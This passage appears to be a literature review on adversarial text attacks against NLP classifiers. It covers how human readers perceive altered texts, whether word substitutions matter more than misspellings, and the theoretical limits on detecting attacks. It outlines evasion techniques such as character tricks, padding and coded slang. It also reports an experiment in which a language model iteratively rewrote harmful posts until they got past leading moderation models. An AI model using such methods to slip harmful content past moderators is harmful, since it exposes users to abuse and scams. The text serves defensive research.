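Most studies that test altered texts on human readers have been small and covered one attack at a time. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers for IMDB, Yelp and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. In the main part of the survey, each person judged five altered and five original texts, one at a time, and never saw both versions of the same text.

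Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, their judgments about alteration would be correct about 69% of the time, almost exactly as often as those of the judges Morris and colleagues tested on TextFooler.

| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected alteration | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
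|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

FGA is a faster version of GeneticAttack. IGA and PSO also use evolutionary search. Kuleshov, another attack from 2018, is named after its first author. CLARE, like BAE and BERT-Attack, takes its words from a language model.

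BAE and CLARE aroused less suspicion than most of the other attacks, but readers gave their texts the original label only slightly more often than chance. Language models favour words that fit the sentence, including some that reverse its opinion, which may be why these texts look natural but lose their label. Counting texts that have lost their label as successful attacks exaggerates how often a classifier makes real mistakes. *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* likewise found that many supposedly successful word-level examples are invalid because their meaning has changed significantly.

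TextFooler and BAE both did better in the study by Mozes and colleagues, whose readers gave the original sentiment to 93% of TextFooler's successful examples and 82% of BAE's. Text length is a likely reason. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, in which a single adjective may express the whole opinion, while a full IMDB review usually expresses its opinion many times.

Unclear wording was closely linked to suspicion. Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear", not much above the rate for original texts. They were worse at finding the changed words, picking out 45% of them in the texts they suspected and 52% when they knew how many words had changed.

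Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that the readers they surveyed were less suspicious of altered texts in which they saw grammar errors, but the analysis may have reversed the answers. The questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. The scores for individual attacks are consistent with a reversal. BERT-Attack has the lowest score for errors when readers saw the altered text alone (24%) but the highest for added errors when they saw it beside the original (55%), and CLARE has the opposite pattern (54% and 16%). If the answers were reversed, readers suspected 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 45% of those they found correct, which seems much more plausible.

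The 60% suspicion rate is probably too high for typical attacks. The researchers sampled texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of altered words. In the main part, more than three quarters of the TextFooler texts had over a fifth of their words changed. Morris and colleagues found an average of 19% in TextFooler's ordinary output on single sentences. FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words, so their suspicion rates are hard to compare with those of the other attacks. The share of texts that kept their label did not vary with the amount of change.

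All the texts were in English, and the only task was sentiment classification. Words such as "riveting" and "dull" determine the label of a review, whereas a news item about football is still about sports after many bad substitutions. The share of altered texts that keep their label may therefore be higher for topic classification.

### Whether readers notice typos more easily

Dyrmishi and colleagues left out misspelling attacks because they considered them easy for people to spot. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested both misspellings and word substitutions on whole research papers, altered to make language models give them higher review scores. The readers were 31 master's and PhD students in a related field.

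The students first saw two papers and had to pick the altered one. Many said they couldn't tell. Those who chose were right 62% of the time for DeepWordBug's misspellings, 63% for TextFooler and 50% for BERT-Attack. So in long papers they were no better at noticing misspellings than TextFooler's substitutions.

In the second task, the students knew a paper had been attacked and by which method, and had to mark the altered paragraph. Here the misspellings were much easier to find. Students found the right paragraph 96% of the time for DeepWordBug, 26% for TextFooler and 8% for BERT-Attack. These published percentages seem to leave out students who said they couldn't tell.

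BERT-Attack's result doesn't show that its changes kept the meaning. The paper's example changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". Few readers would find the new phrase suspicious, although it means the opposite. The paper nevertheless reports a similarity score above 0.98 for the altered sentences and describes the method as preserving meaning.

### Substitutions and rewrites by language models

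Large language models can suggest a synonym for a word in its context, which neither WordNet nor a word embedding does. Wang, Wang and colleagues used this ability in an attack called LLM-Attack. It ranks the words as earlier attacks do, then prompts the Chinese model ChatGLM-Pro for 15 synonyms that keep the sentence's meaning and grammar. It does not replace names or pronouns, because changing them often produces obvious errors.

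Two evaluators compared LLM-Attack's successful examples with those of TextFooler and BAE under the same added constraints. They gave the original label to 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, 78.3% of TextFooler's and 77.2% of BAE's, compared with 90.2% of the unaltered texts. They suspected that 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts had been altered, compared with 56.5% of TextFooler's and 39.1% of BAE's.

These are by far the best human ratings for any of the substitution attacks described here, but the test was small. All the percentages are consistent with 92 judgements per attack, which would mean 46 texts read by two people. The study doesn't report how often the evaluators suspected unaltered texts.

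LLM-Attack fooled BERT on 53.7% of IMDB reviews, 42.3% of Yelp reviews and 25.5% of single sentences. TextFooler succeeded more often even under the same constraints (76.0%, 66.2% and 31.4%). Still, if the ratings are reliable, good substitutions fool BERT far more often than TF-adjusted's results suggest, at least on long reviews.

Recent attacks that don't use a large language model to choose words can still produce awkward text. *LBA* (2026), which presents a word-substitution attack for use with few queries, had GPT-4o assess the fluency of its own examples and those of earlier attacks. HQA-Attack, one of the earlier attacks, had fluency rates between 13% and 50% on four datasets. LBA scored higher than the earlier attacks, but a language model made these judgements, so they don't show what human readers would notice.

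Newer studies of text written by language models mostly let the model rewrite whole sentences or passages. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), a language model generates adversarial sentences without querying the target classifier, and four human evaluators found that the sentences kept the meaning well and sounded natural. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) covers 36 ways of attacking detectors of AI-written text, with six frontier language models. In a sample of 300 rewrites, three annotators judged at least 92% fluent and faithful to the topic. Staying on topic is a much weaker condition than keeping the meaning, since a review that changes from praise to complaint would still meet it.

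Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people and Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories, some true and some invented, to fool a classifier trained to tell the two apart. Other people then rated how well each version followed from a short summary of the original. The model's rewrites were rated as highly as the originals, while the human rewrites were rated lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human attempts. The model was less good at keeping to length, and in 52 of its 330 attempts at least one version was more than 20 words too short.

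Good rewriting didn't guarantee a successful attack. Llama's rewrites led the classifier to label 91% of the invented stories as true but only 4% of the true ones as invented, while people succeeded about half the time in both directions. In an earlier experiment by Mozes and colleagues, 58% of the human examples kept their sentiment, compared with at least 82% of the automated ones. Pfründer and colleagues mistakenly cite that experiment as showing that human substitutions stayed valid more often than automated ones.

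## The argument that meaning-preserving attacks matter more

Researchers who build detectors for word substitutions usually justify the choice in a sentence or two. An early survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), reasons that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words, so a practical attack has to preserve grammar and meaning. Yoo and colleagues object that misspelling attacks break the constraints on meaning and grammar, whereas careful word substitutions can "remain unsuspicious to human inspectors". Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *RTD-Guard*, writing that spell-checkers often filter typos easily and that rewrites of whole sentences seldom succeed, which leaves word substitutions as "the primary practical threat to NLP systems".

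Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A harmful text achieves its purpose only if readers still get its message.
2. It must not make readers suspect that someone has altered it.
3. Misspellings make readers suspicious, or a cheap filter catches them.
4. Word substitutions can keep the message, avoid suspicion and pass the cheap filter.
5. They fool classifiers often enough to matter.

Therefore, research on detection should put word substitutions first.

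The argument holds even if some substitutions are awkward, because someone who wants to get a single phishing email past a filter can discard the awkward versions and send the best. It also holds if misspellings are common. If a service already runs a spell-checker and attackers notice that it blocks their typos, they can switch to real words. A substitution detector would then add more protection than a second spell-checker. On this reading, it doesn't matter much how often attackers use substitutions today.

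### Whether the message must get through

Hardly anyone disputes this premise. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reject most of the rest of the argument, but they agree that an attacker wants both to get past the filter and to convey the message. If readers no longer find the hate speech hateful, the attack has failed, even if it fooled the classifier.

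A possible exception is a company that uses the classifier's labels only to compute totals, because a fake review can distort those even if no person reads it. But the attacker then has no original message to preserve, and can write a new review that the classifier will label as desired. A detector of altered words won't help the company against such fake reviewers.

### Whether readers must not suspect anything

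Chen and colleagues object mainly to the second premise. Their example is a vulgar sentence about a toaster, which PWWS turned into nonsense by changing "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic". A version modelled on real attackers puts a space inside a swear word and adds "peace" three times at the end. Readers can see that somebody has tampered with this version, but they can still understand it. The researchers therefore rank fooling the filter, preserving the message and using few queries as an attacker's main goals, ahead of small changes and good grammar.

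The argument applies wherever the reader cooperates with the sender or is the unwilling target of the message. People who receive leaked company information or read pirated documents don't mind odd wording. The target of an insult may notice the odd spelling and be just as hurt.

It applies much less well to deception. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply to Chen and colleagues that a phishing email must get past the spam filter and then look plausible to the person who opens it. Security courses teach people to look for errors in such emails. A fake review also persuades nobody if it looks computer-written. Chen and colleagues partly agree, saying that spam and fake news get attackers more of the response they want when the text is fluent.

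According to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), large platforms usually have an automated moderator that screens every post and may pass doubtful ones to human moderators. If an attack makes the program classify a post as harmless with high confidence, no human moderator reads it before publication, however strange it looks. Users can still report the post afterwards, but they report insults for being insulting, so tidy wording won't protect the sender.

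Later research has only partly followed Chen and colleagues. *Q-FAKER* uses four of the security tasks they proposed (disinformation, toxic comments, spam and sensitive information) but still scores its attacks on fluency and grammar, which Chen and colleagues consider secondary.

### Whether misspellings give themselves away

Tonni and colleagues directly measured how suspicious altered text looks to readers. They showed crowdworkers 603 sentences from film reviews, along with four altered versions of each, and asked how likely it was that a computer had altered the text. Ratings ran from 1 (very confident it hadn't) to 5 (very confident it had). The misspellings came from Pruthi and colleagues' attack, which could change up to half the words.

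| Version | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
| GeneticAttack (a faster version) | 2.23 | 22% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Misspellings | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

So misspellings looked more suspicious than TextFooler's substitutions, as the argument predicts, but not more suspicious than BAE's. The difference between misspellings and BAE was not statistically significant, and the differences between the originals and both TextFooler and GeneticAttack narrowly missed significance. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found BAE less suspicious than TextFooler. Tonni and colleagues found the reverse and don't know why.

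The question was about alteration by a computer, but a typo often looks like a person's mistake. One of the misspelled reviews began with "gaced" instead of "graced", which a reader could easily attribute to haste. Looking like human error is enough to protect a fake review, but it may not protect a phishing email that claims to come from a bank, where a careless mistake is itself a warning sign.

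The other half of the premise is that a simple filter will catch misspellings, which is true of many that programs make but much less true of those that people make. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues collected more than 600,000 human-written variants from 18 million sentences on the web. They gave each word a code for its sound by keeping the first letter or two, dropping the later vowels and turning the remaining consonants into digits, so "republican" and "republikan" get the same code. They also treated look-alikes such as "@" and "a" as the same letter, then kept only the words within a few letter edits of the original. The results include "demokRATs", "de-pres-sion" and "diiirty".

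Programs rarely invent the misspellings that people use. Le and colleagues used each attack to generate misspellings of offensive words, then searched for them in 34 million online news comments. They found 0.3% of DeepWordBug's misspellings, 7% of TextBugger's and 56% of those from their own collection.

They then attacked BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. As a defence, they stripped accents, converted look-alike characters to ordinary letters and ran NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. A version of DeepWordBug that relied on look-alike characters then succeeded less than 5% of the time. Adding the corrector to the other two steps cut TextBugger's average success rate from 81% to 66%, but cut the rate for the human-written variants only from 81% to 74%.

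This experiment measured correction, and a dictionary test would flag "demokRATs" without working out what it stands for. But in a comment section it would also flag many words that aren't attacks. These false alarms are the test's main drawback, since it takes little compute to run.

### Whether substitutions keep the message

In the human studies of ordinary word-substitution attacks, which all used reviews, readers suspected more than half of the altered texts, and short texts often lost their original label. Chen and colleagues looked at tasks where someone has a reason to attack, and asked three people per text to rate how well the harmful meaning survived, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly).

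They also built a crude attack, ROCKET, from tricks anyone could use. It adds spaces or symbols inside words, deletes, swaps or replaces letters, and pads the text with harmless words. All the attacks had access only to whether BERT passed or rejected a text, not to its confidence scores. The table gives success rates on two datasets per task.

| Attack | Toxic posts: success | Toxic posts: meaning kept | Fake reviews: success | Fake reviews: meaning kept |
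|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10%, 13% | 0.87 | 9%, 18% | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 10%, 20% | 0.94 | 19%, 69% | 1.27 |
| BERT-Attack | 57%, 40% | 0.35 | 43%, 95% | 0.45 |
| DeepWordBug, fewer edits | 56%, 36% | 1.45 | 9%, 42% | 2.00 |
| DeepWordBug, more edits | 85%, 58% | 1.03 | 12%, 69% | 2.00 |
| ROCKET | 72%, 64% | 1.98 | 39%, 97% | 1.78 |

On toxic posts, every substitution attack in the table lost more of the meaning than the misspelling attacks did. This is probably because the classifier reacts to the same few words that carry the insult, so replacing them with milder synonyms also removes the insult. TextFooler preserved meaning much better on fake reviews, where the deception doesn't depend on any single word. Writers of fake reviews also need to avoid suspicion. The argument's premises therefore fit deception far better than they fit abuse.

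ROCKET's results don't show how well misspellings work by themselves, because on toxic posts it also added "peace" up to 180 times after the original text. A rule against excessive repetition would stop that.

Defenders of the argument can answer that these attacks are old and that attackers will use better ones. LLM-Attack, which takes its synonyms from a large language model, aroused little suspicion in a small test. Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict how suspicious people would find a sentence, then made TextFooler reject candidates with a high predicted score. Crowdworkers compared 23 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence from ordinary TextFooler and one from the constrained version, and preferred the constrained version in 18. The researchers had picked sentences on which TextFooler did badly, and the constraint lowered the average suspicion score of these sentences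 from 2.61 to 2.26, about the level of TextFooler's usual output. So an attacker can remove the worst substitutions, but the experiment doesn't show that the rest become undetectable.

### Whether substitutions succeed often enough

Attacks with better wording succeed less often. TF-adjusted, with its stricter constraints, seldom fooled BERT, and LLM-Attack succeeded less often than TextFooler. All of these attacks had access to the classifier's confidence, which an attacker can use to check whether a replacement brings the classifier closer to a mistake, but spam filters normally don't reveal their confidence.

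Chen and colleagues' results on spam show how much harder an attack can be. TextFooler succeeded on 0.2% of emails in one collection and 0.1% in the other. BERT-Attack managed about 2% and 1%, and even ROCKET succeeded on no more than 6.5%. The researchers attribute the low rates to the missing confidence scores and the filters' accuracy, which was above 99%. DeepWordBug's misspellings did no better than the word substitutions, so both kinds of attack performed poorly here.

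Even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who sends enough messages, but each attempt takes many queries. TextFooler averaged 962 queries per email in the first spam collection. If that average includes failed attempts, each success takes nearly half a million queries, and a filter's operator might well notice that much traffic.

The premise looks stronger for misinformation. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that simulates content moderation on four tasks, including fact checking and detecting hyperpartisan news. It reports that meaning-preserving changes can mislead the classifiers. Because its attacks replace characters as well as words, this result shows that the classifiers are fragile but does not isolate the effect of word substitution.

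### What real attackers do

Two of these papers contradict each other on how common word-level attacks are in practice. Zhu, Li and colleagues call them "the most prevalent threat to production NLP systems", but Chen and colleagues write that they "rarely happen in reality" and that real attackers mostly edit characters.

Zhu, Li and colleagues cite no data on attackers, and they test their detector on Yoo and colleagues' collection of film reviews, restaurant reviews and news items. Chen and colleagues offer somewhat more evidence: practitioners' experience, a security study of images used in illegal advertising, and five altered posts from Chinese social media. In one post, an invitation to a sex chat contains wrong characters that resemble the right ones. In another, a link to stolen photographs of a celebrity is followed by words about teeth and red, swollen gums. These examples show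 that such tricks exist, but five posts are too few to show that they are the most common.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* cites studies of other deliberate misspellings, such as look-alike characters that disguise abusive comments and elaborate spelling variants used in communities that promote eating disorders.

The largest collection of real evasions here is Chinese. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) gathered 5,002 texts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social-media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The writers had replaced characters with others that sound similar, split characters into their parts, inserted symbols and used coded expressions. Many of these evasions are the Chinese counterparts of misspellings. The third premise is weakest in Chinese because a dictionary test hardly works there.

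Collections of this sort are biased in favour of the argument's critics because they consist of attacks that somebody noticed. Researchers are less likely to see a scam worded smoothly enough to avoid suspicion, or a fake review that everyone believed. The scarcity of skilful word substitutions in such data is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, collected 620,045 posts about video games from Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo rather than relying on user reports. A little under half of the posts were about romance games aimed at women. The researchers used a language model to find the toxic posts. Of the distinct toxic expressions on Weibo, 40% involved slang, abbreviation, substitution or a similar variation, compared with 23% on Reddit. Slang was the largest group on Weibo, at 26% of expressions, while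 letter abbreviations made up about 7%. The researchers left out deleted posts, so the counts exclude whatever moderators removed. People also use slang for reasons unrelated to moderation.

Slang and code words are hard to classify as either kind of attack. Someone who replaces a banned word with an innocent one that insiders understand has made a word substitution, and a spell-checker will accept the new word. But the new word isn't a synonym, and an outsider may miss the message. TextFooler and similar attacks don't search for such words. Real attackers may well substitute words often, but in a different way from the attacks in the benchmarks.

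Jian and colleagues also question the goal itself, because they think a moderator should recognise harm whether or not anyone has altered the text. Over twelve rounds, they had a language model rewrite harmful texts, see whether a moderating model caught them, and revise its strategy. On average, 80% of the rewrites got past seven leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while another model judged the harmful meaning still recognisable. The rewrites could look altered. Training three smaller moderators on real moderation data hardly helped. If moderators fail this often, a detector of alterations could still be useful as a second check that sends suspicious posts to a person. But it would have to handle all the tricks that attackers combine, which weakens the case for starting with synonyms.

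### Three senses of "important"

An attack can matter because it is the most common now, because it does the most damage when it succeeds, or because existing defences cover it least. The argument that meaning-preserving attacks matter more is easy to accept if these three reasons are confused with one another.

| Premise | Most common now | Most damaging | Least covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The message must get through | no | yes | no |
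| 2. Readers must not suspect alteration | no | yes, for deception | no |
| 3. Misspellings look suspicious or a filter catches them | no | partly | yes |
| 4. Substitutions keep the message, avoid suspicion and pass the filter | no | yes | yes |
| 5. Substitutions fool classifiers often enough | no | partly | yes |

The premises describe what an attacker could do, not how often attackers use word substitutions, so they can't support the claim that such attacks are the most prevalent. Yoo and colleagues themselves mention the "sparsity of adversarial samples in the real world" as a reason to build detectors that need no attacked texts for training.

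The argument that meaning-preserving attacks do more damage depends on the purpose of the text. A misspelled threat that reaches its target does as much harm as a correctly spelled one. Natural wording probably makes a phishing email more effective, but the studies above measure classifier errors and readers' opinions, not money lost or people hurt. A scammer can also write a fluent message from scratch instead of altering an existing one.

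The best reason for studying word substitutions is to cover gaps in the defences. *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, draws the distinction in its title when discussing why adversarial examples matter. A gap can be worth studying before anyone has caught an attacker using it. But whether substitutions are a larger gap than misspellings depends on which defences a service already has.

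Chen and colleagues, for example, tested a detector built for word substitutions, which looks for unusually rare words, on attacked tweets containing hate speech or offensive language. It caught 86% of the tweets altered by TextFooler and 90% of those altered by PWWS, but only 12% of DeepWordBug's when it made fewer edits and 1% when it made more. A service that relied on this detector alone would therefore miss misspellings more often than substitutions. The researchers didn't test a spell-checker, which would probably have done better on misspellings than on substitutions, as the spelling corrector did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. A service that ran both would still miss many of BERT-Attack's tweets, since the rare-word detector caught only a third of them and most of the new words are correctly spelled. However, Chen and colleagues' readers judged that BERT-Attack had removed most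 of the abuse from the toxic posts it altered.

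## Why a substituted word need not look abnormal

A dictionary check can flag the misspelling "flim" without the original text, but nobody can tell from the word "movie" alone whether the writer chose it or an attacker substituted it for "film". This is the main theoretical reason to expect word substitutions to be harder to detect than misspellings.

### Adversarial to what?

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes misclassified inputs from adversarial ones. An input is misclassified if the classifier gives it the wrong label. A misclassified input is adversarial to another input, x, if it is close to x and gets a different label from x. Whether a text is adversarial therefore depends on the text it is compared with, as well as on its own correct label.

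Whether a text is adversarial also depends on the classifier. Freiesleben points out that a classifier that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples. Retraining an imperfect classifier can make an adversarial text harmless without changing a word.

The definition that Yoo and colleagues use has the same structure, since each of its constraints compares the altered text with the original. But a detector has only the text it is checking and, at most, access to the classifier. If it also had the original, it could compare the two word by word.

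A text can be adversarial to one original but not to another. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) start from the phrase "a deep and meaningful film", where changing "film" to "movie" does not affect the classifier's answer. They then alter the phrase slightly so that it ends in "moving film", and the same swap changes the answer. The "moving movie" version is adversarial to the "moving film" version, but not to "a deep and meaningful film", because it means something different.

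### One sentence with two histories

Suppose the classifier correctly labels the "moving film" sentence positive and wrongly labels the "moving movie" sentence negative. The second sentence could reach a review site in two ways:

- A viewer writes "movie", and the classifier makes a mistake. Nobody has altered anything.
- A viewer writes "film", and an attacker changes it to "movie" to cause the mistake.

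The words are identical in both cases, and so are the classifier's label, confidence and internal calculations. A detector that works only from the text and the classifier must therefore give both the same suspicion score, so it will flag both or neither, however much training data it had.

Freiesleben's definition doesn't separate them either. Under it, the first viewer's sentence counts as adversarial relative to the "film" version, although nobody wrote that version. The definition depends on how close the texts are and on their labels, but a detector has to determine whether someone altered the text.

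Other records, such as a log of the queries an attacker sent while searching for a word that works, might reveal the substitution. The argument applies only to detectors that judge a text without such records.

Sentences whose classification changes when a word is replaced by a synonym seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues searched for them near film-review sentences, using a language model to suggest small, natural-sounding changes. Even with classifiers trained to resist word substitutions, they found such a sentence near about 96% of the test sentences, after changing 1.3 words on average. Ordinary attacks, which must change the classification of the test sentence itself, succeeded against such classifiers 23% to 72% of the time.

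However, the language model checked the sentence only before the synonym swap. In one published example, the swap turns "a bad high school production of musicals" into an "unhealthy" one, which hardly anyone would write. So some of these sentences are unlikely to have come from an ordinary writer.

### Attacks, honest errors and odd wording

Whether a text looks odd does not reliably show whether it was attacked. The table uses attacks described earlier and a news item that Zhu and colleagues reproduce in *RTD-Guard*.

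| Text | Attacker altered it | Classifier is wrong | Wording looks odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skip the films and buy…" | yes | yes | hardly |
| "some clever smithereens" | yes | yes | yes |
| A viewer's own "moving movie" | no | yes | no |
| A report on the cyclist Leontien Zijlaard-van Moorsel at the Vouliagmeni Olympic Centre | no | no | yes |

Zhu and colleagues note that the least natural words in clean text are typically names, rare entities and connecting words. Their detector selects the five words or word fragments that fit their context worst. In an attacked news item about a family adopting a child, it selected parts of the attacker's words "enact" and "Clockwork", but two of its five selections were remnants of a garbled apostrophe that was already in the original text.

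A detector can also score well just by recognising the classifier's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues list BERT's accuracy on news topics as 92.5%, so it mislabels about 7.5% of clean items. A detector that flagged exactly the texts BERT gets wrong would catch every successful attack at a false positive rate of 7.5%, for an AUC of 0.96, even though it couldn't tell an attack from an ordinary error. Such a detector would be hard to build, since anyone who could recognise all of BERT's mistakes could also correct most of them, but part of a real detector's score may come from recognising mistakes rather than attacks.

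*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) uses only correctly classified texts as its clean examples, so the imaginary detector would get a perfect score on the paper's test.

In their own method, Liu and colleagues assume that an attack moves a text out of its class's region and into another class's region, where it fits badly. They expect an attacked text to lie farther from the nearest training text with the same predicted label than the original did. This seems likely to hold for many unintentional errors too. Liu and colleagues warn that their assumption may hold less well for text than for images, because embeddings capture meaning imperfectly and most attacks alter the words rather than the embeddings. They therefore combine distances from several language models.

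### The label problem

Many detectors, like the attacker, try to find the words that most influence the classifier. But the attacker has information that the defender lacks. TextFooler's word ranking, as Jin and colleagues specify it, relies on the correct label, whereas the defender sees only the altered text and its wrong label.

Here is an invented example with two labels. The attacker replaces "superb" with "commendable", which the classifier treats as weaker praise.

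| Text | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A superb film despite a slow start | 85% | 15% |
| A film despite a slow start | 30% | 70% |
| A commendable film despite a slow start | 40% | 60% |
| A commendable film despite a start | 80% | 20% |

Deleting "superb" lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label by 55 points, so the attacker ranks it first for replacement. The defender receives the version with "commendable" in its place, which the classifier labels negative, and looks for the words that led to that label. Deleting "slow" lowers the confidence in "negative" by 40 points, while deleting "commendable" raises it by 10. The defender therefore suspects "slow", which the reviewer wrote, and ranks the attacker's word near the bottom.

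This happens because the attack removed support for the correct label. If the new word had supported the wrong label, the defender's ranking would have found it. The defender could also rank the words by their support for the opposite label, which would put "commendable" first, but in a clean review the same ranking would pick out words that nobody had changed.

Zhu and colleagues write that the change of label "severely degrades" detection based on word importance, but their own results suggest a milder effect, since two such detectors, GradMask and WDR, still had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.98. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) presents another such detector, which hides important words and measures how far the text's embedding moves. The paper reports at least 85% accuracy across three datasets and three kinds of attack. For word-level attacks, detection tended to work better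 where the importance ranking was better at finding the altered words, with a correlation above 0.65.

These detectors may still work partly because attacks usually stop as soon as the label flips. In the three examples Zhu and colleagues print, BERT's confidence was 97% to 99% on the originals and 54% to 72% on the attacked versions. When a prediction is that close to the boundary, hiding a few words can reverse it even if they aren't exactly the ones the attacker changed.

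### A limit on every detector

Detection fails completely when the same sentence could be either original text or the result of a substitution. How well a detector can do overall depends on how much clean and attacked texts overlap.

Let P be the probability distribution of clean texts and Q that of attacked texts. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same group of texts:

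TV = max |Q(A) − P(A)|, over all groups of texts A.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions of text is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. The share of probability they have in common is 1 − TV.

At any threshold, a detector flags some group of texts. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of that group under Q, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability under P. The difference between them can't exceed the largest possible difference, so

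TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

This also limits the AUC, which is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. The curve can't rise above FPR + TV or above 1, and the area under that ceiling gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues give both bounds in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) and credit the second to Sadasivan and colleagues (2023). *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) restates them. These papers are about distinguishing human work from AI output, but the proof works for any two distributions.

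If the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and attacked texts is 0.3, no detector can have an AUC above 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. At a false positive rate of 10%, a detector can catch at most 40% of the attacked texts.

A detector could reach these limits if 30% of attacked texts could only have come from an attack, 30% of clean texts could only have come from an honest writer, and the rest were equally likely to have come from either. It would flag all of the first group, then flag ambiguous texts at random until it reached the allowed rate of false alarms. The random flags would add 10 percentage points to both rates, so the detector would catch 40% of attacked texts and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones.

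If the difference is spread across more texts, even the best detector falls short of the limits. Suppose a style of wording occurs in 80% of attacked texts and 50% of clean ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is again 0.3, but the best possible AUC is 0.65. At a false positive rate of 10%, the best detector would catch only 16% of attacks.

Access to the classifier doesn't raise these limits, because the classifier is a fixed procedure and any information a detector gets by running it is already determined by the text. Running the classifier can still make attacked texts much easier to tell from clean ones.

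The bound also shows why a misspelling can be evidence of an attack, even though an honest writer can type "flim" by accident. Suppose "flim" occurs in one clean review in 100,000 and one attacked review in 1,000. A review that contains it is then 100 times as likely under Q as under P. If "movie" occurs in 40% of both, its presence is not evidence either way. The more common a word is in attacked text relative to clean text, the stronger the evidence of an attack, but a correctly spelled substitute can be common in both. The same comparison applies to whole texts, so an ordinary word in an unusual place can still raise suspicion.

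A detector can also combine evidence from several texts. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance between the two kinds of source approaches 1 as the number of independent texts from one source grows. In the example where 30% of attacked texts are detectable, if an attacker altered all ten of an account's reviews, the probability that none would be detected is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Combining texts helps much less if the attacker posts each one from a new account.

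### Running the bound backwards

A detector's score also provides a minimum for TV. The AUC bound is the same as

AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2,

so an AUC of 0.98 requires (1 − TV)² to be at most 0.04, and TV to be at least 0.8. Some detectors do reach 0.98 on the attacks in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. Clean and attacked texts there can have no more than about a fifth of their probability in common, so those attacks leave strong traces, even though a substitution need not leave any.

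That minimum applies to a particular attack on a particular classifier and dataset, not to word substitution in general. An attack with better wording, or an attacker who knows the detector, could produce a lower TV. The traces also need not be in the wording, since the classifier gets most of the clean texts right and all of the attacked texts wrong.

A low AUC is much less informative. When BAE attacked BERT on single sentences, Yoo and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.81, which shows only that TV is at least 0.38. The true value could be far higher, because another detector might use evidence that this one does not.

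### Absent evidence and evidence that is hard to find

Detection can fail because clean and attacked texts barely differ, in which case no amount of data or computing power will help. It can also fail because the detector measures the wrong thing. The best possible detector would compare a text's probability under Q with its probability under P, but nobody knows either distribution, so real detectors use proxies.

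BAE's attacks on news items show how much the substitute matters. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, had an AUC of 0.66. Their own detector reached 0.98 on the same attack and dataset. Someone relying on perplexity alone might have wrongly concluded that BAE leaves little evidence.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, makes the distinction precise for worst-case attacks. The result concerns a system that may refuse to label an input. On text, it works roughly as follows. Suppose the system labels a clean review correctly, and for every version with up to six words replaced by synonyms, it either gives the correct label or refuses. Someone could then build a classifier that never refuses and labels every version with up to three replaced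 words correctly:

1. Run the system on the altered review. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the texts that differ from the altered review by up to three further replacements until the system accepts one, and use that text's label.

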